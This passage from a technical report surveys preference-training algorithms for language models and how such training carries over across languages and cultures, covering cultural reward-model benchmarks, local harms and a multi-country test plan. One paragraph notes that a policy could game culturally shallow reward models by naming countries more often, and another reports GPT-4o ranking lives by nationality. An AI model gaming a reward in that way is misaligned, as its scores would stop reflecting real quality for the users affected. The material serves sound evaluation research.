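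Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for a critic. In their view, PPO was designed for policies that start out nearly random and that one noisy update can ruin. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, and the reward model scores only finished answers. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. Rewards were highest with λ at 1, the setting that relies least on the critic's intermediate predictions.

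They also tested token-level credit by comparing plain REINFORCE with a version that uses a learned baseline at every token. Plain REINFORCE did slightly better in all three experiments, by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. But the dialogue replies from these two methods averaged fewer than 50 tokens on the Llama model, so a critic had little credit to divide among tokens. The result is a good reason to leave out the critic for short replies, but it is weak evidence about tasks that take thousands of tokens. For those, the benefit of a critic depends on training one that avoids the failures in the previous section.

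### What developers report using

Public accounts of large models show a move away from PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. According to Hou and colleagues, the Llama 3 report describes only DPO. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO, which DeepSeek-V2 also used, and reports that it brought the model closer to human preferences. The more recent Kimi recipes mentioned in the first section have no reference model, which rules out standard DPO for that stage.

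Model size alone is a strong reason to avoid a critic, so these choices don't show that the simpler algorithms produce better answers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at 16 bytes each, training a critic of the same size would take nearly 11 terabytes of extra memory.

### A guide to choosing

Most teams should spend on better comparisons before trying a more complicated algorithm. The 74 PPO runs priced earlier would cost about $50,000, which would also buy 6,250 crowd comparisons with three judgements each. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that better data would usually help more. That data need not come from people, since their best dataset used AI labels.

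| Situation | Start with | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget, with comparisons of the current model's own answers | DPO | The probability of the preferred answers |
| Small budget, with only comparisons of other models' answers | Fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO | Quality on prompts unlike those in the data |
| A reliable reward model and short answers | RLOO with four answers per prompt | Win rates at equal length |
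| Long answers and limited memory | PS-PPO | Independent judgements, since the published gains are in reward |
| Long tasks with many steps, and money for failed runs | PPO with a critic | Whether it beats RLOO with the same reward model |
| Answers that a program can check | Dr. GRPO | Answer length, and the share of groups with identical rewards |

DPO is a sensible first experiment even for a team that expects to use something else, because a run costs little. If DPO improves the answers and then stalls, the team can collect comparisons of the new model's answers and run it again. If that stalls too, the team can use the same comparisons to train a reward model for RLOO. A critic is worth adding only if it outperforms RLOO in a test where both methods use the same reward model, the same number of sampled answers and several seeds, and are tuned with equal effort.

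## Testing whether the result holds in other languages and cultures

Users who had no part in the comparisons may find a trained model worse because the training did not carry over to their language, leaving the answers clumsy or unhelpful. The answers may also be fluent but suit a different society. For example, a reply in flawless Japanese can still give American advice about what to take to a wedding. Translated tests can detect the first problem but usually miss the second, because the people who prepare them tend to remove prompts that depend on local knowledge.

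### Does the training carry over to another language?

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) found that the result largely holds in other languages. The researchers trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested summarising in six languages and conversation in three. In the best cases, speakers of the other language preferred the improved model to the fine-tuned model it started from more than 70% of the time.

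A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to give higher scores to particular words, which a policy writing in the same language can overuse. Their direct evidence for this is thin, since word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they did not. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also found that reward models trained on English beat those trained on the target language, by 3–4% on average on a multilingual benchmark.

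Preference training in a few languages carries over to other languages better than training in English alone. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, a model that covers 23 languages. They trained it on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or spread over five languages. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's in languages left out of the preference training, with ties allowed.

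| Training | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| DPO, five languages | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| RLOO, English only | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| RLOO, five languages | 54.9% | 35.5% |

With ties excluded, the model trained with RLOO won 54% of comparisons after English-only training and 61% after training in five languages. DPO barely improved on the starting model in either case. The two RLOO figures cover slightly different sets of languages (22 and 18), but the average over all 23 rose by a similar amount. Spreading the same number of prompts over all 23 languages did not improve RLOO's results further.

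These gains may have little to do with anyone's culture, because no human made the comparisons and the test prompts left out cultural and geographic references. For languages other than English, each pair contained one answer a model wrote directly in the language and one machine-translated from English, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time. Much of what the policy learned may have been to avoid sounding translated.

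Reward models still lose accuracy outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages. Language models prompted to judge the answers lost 3% on average, while reward models that output a score and models trained with DPO each lost more than 8%. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because an English-trained reward model can be the best one available for Turkish and still be less accurate in Turkish than in English. Among the ten best models, the loss averaged 6.2 points on general chat and 2.3 on reasoning, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the language.

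More recently, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a very simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using only a language model's internal activations. It reached 65–69% accuracy across seven languages: German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian and Japanese. On Anthropic's English dialogues it reached only about 60%, close to the rate at which people agree on the preferred answer. The datasets differ, but the results give no sign that information about preferences is harder to find outside English. However, all seven languages are widely used, and the experiment did not test whether training in one helps in another.

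Galatolo and Beloucif also report 58–60% for Amharic, the lowest figure among the African languages they tried. That figure is for telling positive from negative sentiment, so it cannot be compared with the 65–69% as a measure of how well preferences carry over.

### Can reward models recognise a culturally appropriate answer?

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models on ten cultures, each associated with a different language. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, such as idioms. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

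Qwen3-235B, a language model from China prompted to act as a judge, had the highest average, at 76.5%. The best model that outputs a score reached 73.0%. On a subset covering Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, the weakest model in the main comparison scored 37.1%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% on German culture, but only 71.5% on the English set and 69.9% on Arabic culture. Each culture has its own questions, so these scores do not show that the model understands German culture better than the others.

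To test what the reward models' scores depended on, the researchers edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. One edit changed the relevant cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. The others left the fact intact and either removed the name, rephrased the sentence or translated the answer. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the others. Three of the ten models tested, all among the strongest, showed this pattern. The other seven models' scores changed more after the surface edits than after the factual one. A policy trained against one of those seven could raise its score by mentioning a country's name more often.

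CARB also gives the clearest evidence that language and culture need separate tests. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural knowledge and conversation. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in those results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, the translated test, explained less than 10%.

The benchmark measures knowledge of a culture better than it measures people's preferences. Language models wrote the suitable answers from reference material about the right culture and the unsuitable ones from material about a different culture. Each prompt therefore has a single correct answer, even when the prompt comes from a values survey on which people in that country disagree. Recognising a clearly expressed preference is a separate skill, and reward models are poor at it even in English. *RMGAP*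 (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers that differed only in style, with prompts that made clear which style the user wanted. The best model picked the answer in that style 49% of the time.

### What local judgements add

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers. Native speakers who grew up with the culture in question rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it suits local expectations. The researchers used DPO to train four models on the best and worst answer to each question. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture against a human reference answer. The table shows average scores before and after training.

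| | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already know something about a culture and does little for other models. Mistral 7B fits this conclusion, since it started low on Chinese culture and gained little. But Llama 3.1 8B started almost as low and gained more than any other model did on any culture.

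An experiment with Japanese better supports the idea that knowledge comes first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 on Japanese culture, and training on the local judgements raised this to 3.11. A version that other developers had trained further on a large body of Japanese text scored 5.69, and training on the local judgements raised this to 6.01. The Japanese text therefore added about three points, while the local judgements added less than half a point.

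Models sometimes improved without local judgements. On Arab culture, general preference data translated into Arabic gave Gemma 2 9B more than four fifths of the gain it got from CARE's cultural data, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a slightly larger gain than CARE did. On Chinese culture, the same kind of general data lowered Gemma's score slightly, while CARE raised it by 0.4. A team should therefore try general data in the target language as a baseline before crediting an improvement to cultural data.

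CARE's main raters were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. Additional raters largely agreed with them, which suggests the questions have answers most locals would accept, but so few people cannot represent a country's range of opinion. Some of the questions also test trivia more than everyday knowledge. Native speakers immediately knew the answers to 87–100% of the questions about social norms and everyday customs, but to only 17% of those about specific Japanese people, places and things.

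### Harms that outsiders may miss

A chatbot can also give offence that only locals would notice. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of eight languages were paid to write about 900 prompts in each language, designed to draw out harmful answers. They marked each prompt as global, if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or local. One local prompt asks in Filipino why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has long left out, should not be educated.

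The researchers trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages, using fine-tuning followed by DPO. Harmful answers to global prompts fell by 64% and those to local prompts by 60%. On average, safety training therefore carries over to local harms almost as well as to global ones, although harmful answers to local prompts increased in French.

Training only on local harms worked best, cutting global harms by 78% and local ones by 71%. This is encouraging for teams that can collect only a few local prompts. Oddly, adding global prompts made both reductions smaller, though differences between training runs may partly explain this.

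GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful, and native speakers checked a sample. The native speakers judged 56.7% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 30.5% after training, a 46% reduction. GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%, a 53% reduction. Training reduced harm by either measure, but a team relying on GPT-4 would have put the trained model's rate of harmful answers at about half what native speakers found.

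### What training did to finished models

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared versions of released chat models from before and after each stage of training. Their tests covered English dialects, other languages and opinions.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the models had to supply the word. Before any fine-tuning, the models did about equally badly on all three dialects. After fine-tuning, they did better on all three, but the gap between dialects had grown from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17. One model gained 29 points on American English, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian.

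Supervised fine-tuning caused most of this gap. Preference training had a much smaller effect, although in one model it gave American English a further significant gain. GPT-4 made the comparisons for three of the four chat models, so human annotators did not cause the gap in those models.

Performance in other languages often improved. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and did not fall significantly in any. On a harder task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, two of the models improved in most languages, while a third, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six of the nine. The fine-tuning data probably explains the difference. About 13% of the data for Tülu 2, one of the models that improved, was in languages other than English, apparently by accident, while Zephyr's data was 99.9% English.

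Ryan and colleagues asked the models 245 opinion survey questions. After training, the models' answers were closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before training, every model's answers had matched Nigerian opinion more closely than American opinion, and afterwards the order reversed. Relative agreement with German and Australian opinion hardly changed.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train one of the chat models, Starling. On questions such as which country has the best flag, it rated nearly every other country below the United States, and its ranking closely matched Americans' answers in Gallup polling. Yet the trained chat model did not adopt this ranking. The researchers think this is because the training prompts rarely touched on the subject, so the reward model's bias did not take effect. Auditing a reward model can therefore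 reveal a risk of bias, but finding out whether the chat model has become biased requires testing the chat model itself.

Galatolo and Beloucif found related evidence in newer models. On PRISM, the multinational dataset described earlier, preferred and rejected answers produced clearly different activations in a pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the model's released chat version. On standard preference datasets, the difference was larger in the chat version. They infer that such chat models make poor judges for people outside the mainstream. That is plausible, but the finding concerns internal activations, and the published example is a model with one billion parameters.

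### How far to trust survey-style tests

Ryan and colleagues tested opinions in a common way, by giving a model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people in each country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show how much the results of such tests can depend on the way the questions are presented. They gave 180 questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries.

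They also found that a country's values on a few topics are a poor guide to its values on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism, and then tried to recover the groups from only one or two dimensions. The results were close to chance, both for real survey data and for models answering on behalf of each country. A model or a neighbouring country may therefore match a country on family life but differ from it on authority.

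Khan and colleagues retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They found a similar ranking when the model had to favour one country or the other, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The model avoids ranking lives when it has a neutral option, but it may still have a leaning, because its forced choices were not evenly spread. These results don't settle which version is right. A program that has to choose between two job applicants faces a forced choice, while a chatbot answering an open question can usually stay neutral.

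People's answers also change with the format of a survey, and Khan and colleagues did not ask people the reversed questions. Their experiment therefore shows that models are unstable, but not that they are less stable than human respondents.

The second objection is to the finding that models cannot be steered. When told to answer as people from a given country would, models gave answers about six times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another, or about twice as far with optimised prompts. If the human answers are national averages, the comparison itself probably produces some of this distance. For example, if half the people in one country agree with a statement and 60% in another do, the averages are only 0.1 apart, but any one person, who scores 1 for agreeing or 0 for disagreeing, is at least 0.4 from both.

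Khan and colleagues write that such evaluations are not "fundamentally invalid", and they cite researchers who defend them in narrow cases. But the instability is hard to dismiss. Khan's team saw erratic answers when models responded on behalf of different countries, while *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. We would expect such different findings if the method determines much of the result.

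This criticism affects some findings in this section more than others. The dialect gap and the gains in reading comprehension still hold because they come from tasks with right answers. So does the transfer between languages, which was measured by comparing full answers, with people making some of the comparisons. CARE and the study of local harms also used open-ended answers, and their main weaknesses are the small number of raters and the AI judge. CARB's results on values are less secure than its results on everyday knowledge. The shift towards American opinion is the weakest finding. It appeared in all the models tested, but it amounts to a few percentage points and can't be relied on until it has been reproduced in a different format.

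### A test plan

Suppose a team has trained a model on comparisons from the United States and wants to release it elsewhere. It should choose test languages by expected use, then add at least one language with little text online and at least two countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco. If the model does well in one of those countries and badly in the other, language alone cannot explain the difference.

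Each country needs two sets of open-ended prompts. The first has 400 ordinary requests that are the same in every country, translated and then checked by a native speaker. The second has 400 requests that local people write about topics such as etiquette, family, religion, officials and school. With 400 prompts in each set, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in win rate between the two sets.

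Local annotators then compare the trained model's answer with the answer the model gave before preference training, without knowing which is which. They also mark whether each answer would be acceptable where they live, because annotators can prefer the trained model's answer every time and it can still be wrong. Three people should judge each prompt, which costs about $6,400 per country at the crowd price used earlier, though local pay will change this. Under the assumptions in the section on choosing annotators, ten judgements from each of 240 people provide as much information as about 1,260 independent judgements, while 100 judgements from each of 24 people provide only as much as about 220.

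The team needs to break down the results within each country by the divisions that matter there, such as region, religion, age or education. A national win rate of 54% may mean that people throughout the country slightly prefer the new model, or that one half prefers it 70% of the time and the other half 38%. More data from the country would help in the first case. In the second, the team needs one of the methods for conflicting preferences described earlier.

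The team should keep prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in a separate set and have local people judge the responses. An AI judge can do part of the judging only if it passes the earlier checks in each country. If the team asks multiple-choice questions, it should present the options in both orders, with and without a neutral choice, and report only the differences that persist across all versions.

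A team should set its threshold for collecting new data before it sees the results. One reasonable rule is to collect more when a win rate is at least ten points below the American one, or when more than a third of the local prompts get no acceptable answer from either model. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Win rate, shared prompts | Win rate, local prompts | Local prompts with no acceptable answer | What to do |
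|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 69% | 6% | |
| Country A | 68% | 65% | 10% | Release, and test again after the next training run |
| Country B | 69% | 54% | 14% | Collect local comparisons |
| Country C | 56% | 55% | 16% | Add general comparisons in several languages |
| Country D | 66% | 61% | 45% | Train on more local text first |

Country D's result matches the Japanese experiment, in which training on text had a much larger effect than training on preferences. If neither model has learned the local custom, annotators can only choose between two wrong answers.

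For Country B, a first purchase of about 500 comparisons may be enough to learn whether more would help. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs to train their simple classifier, had it label up to 50,000 more, and trained models on those. These models beat models trained directly on the 500 pairs. But the training experiments used standard preference datasets, so the team should set aside some of the local comparisons to check the classifier's labels. It should then repeat the country test with new prompts and new annotators, and buy more comparisons only if the local win rate has risen.
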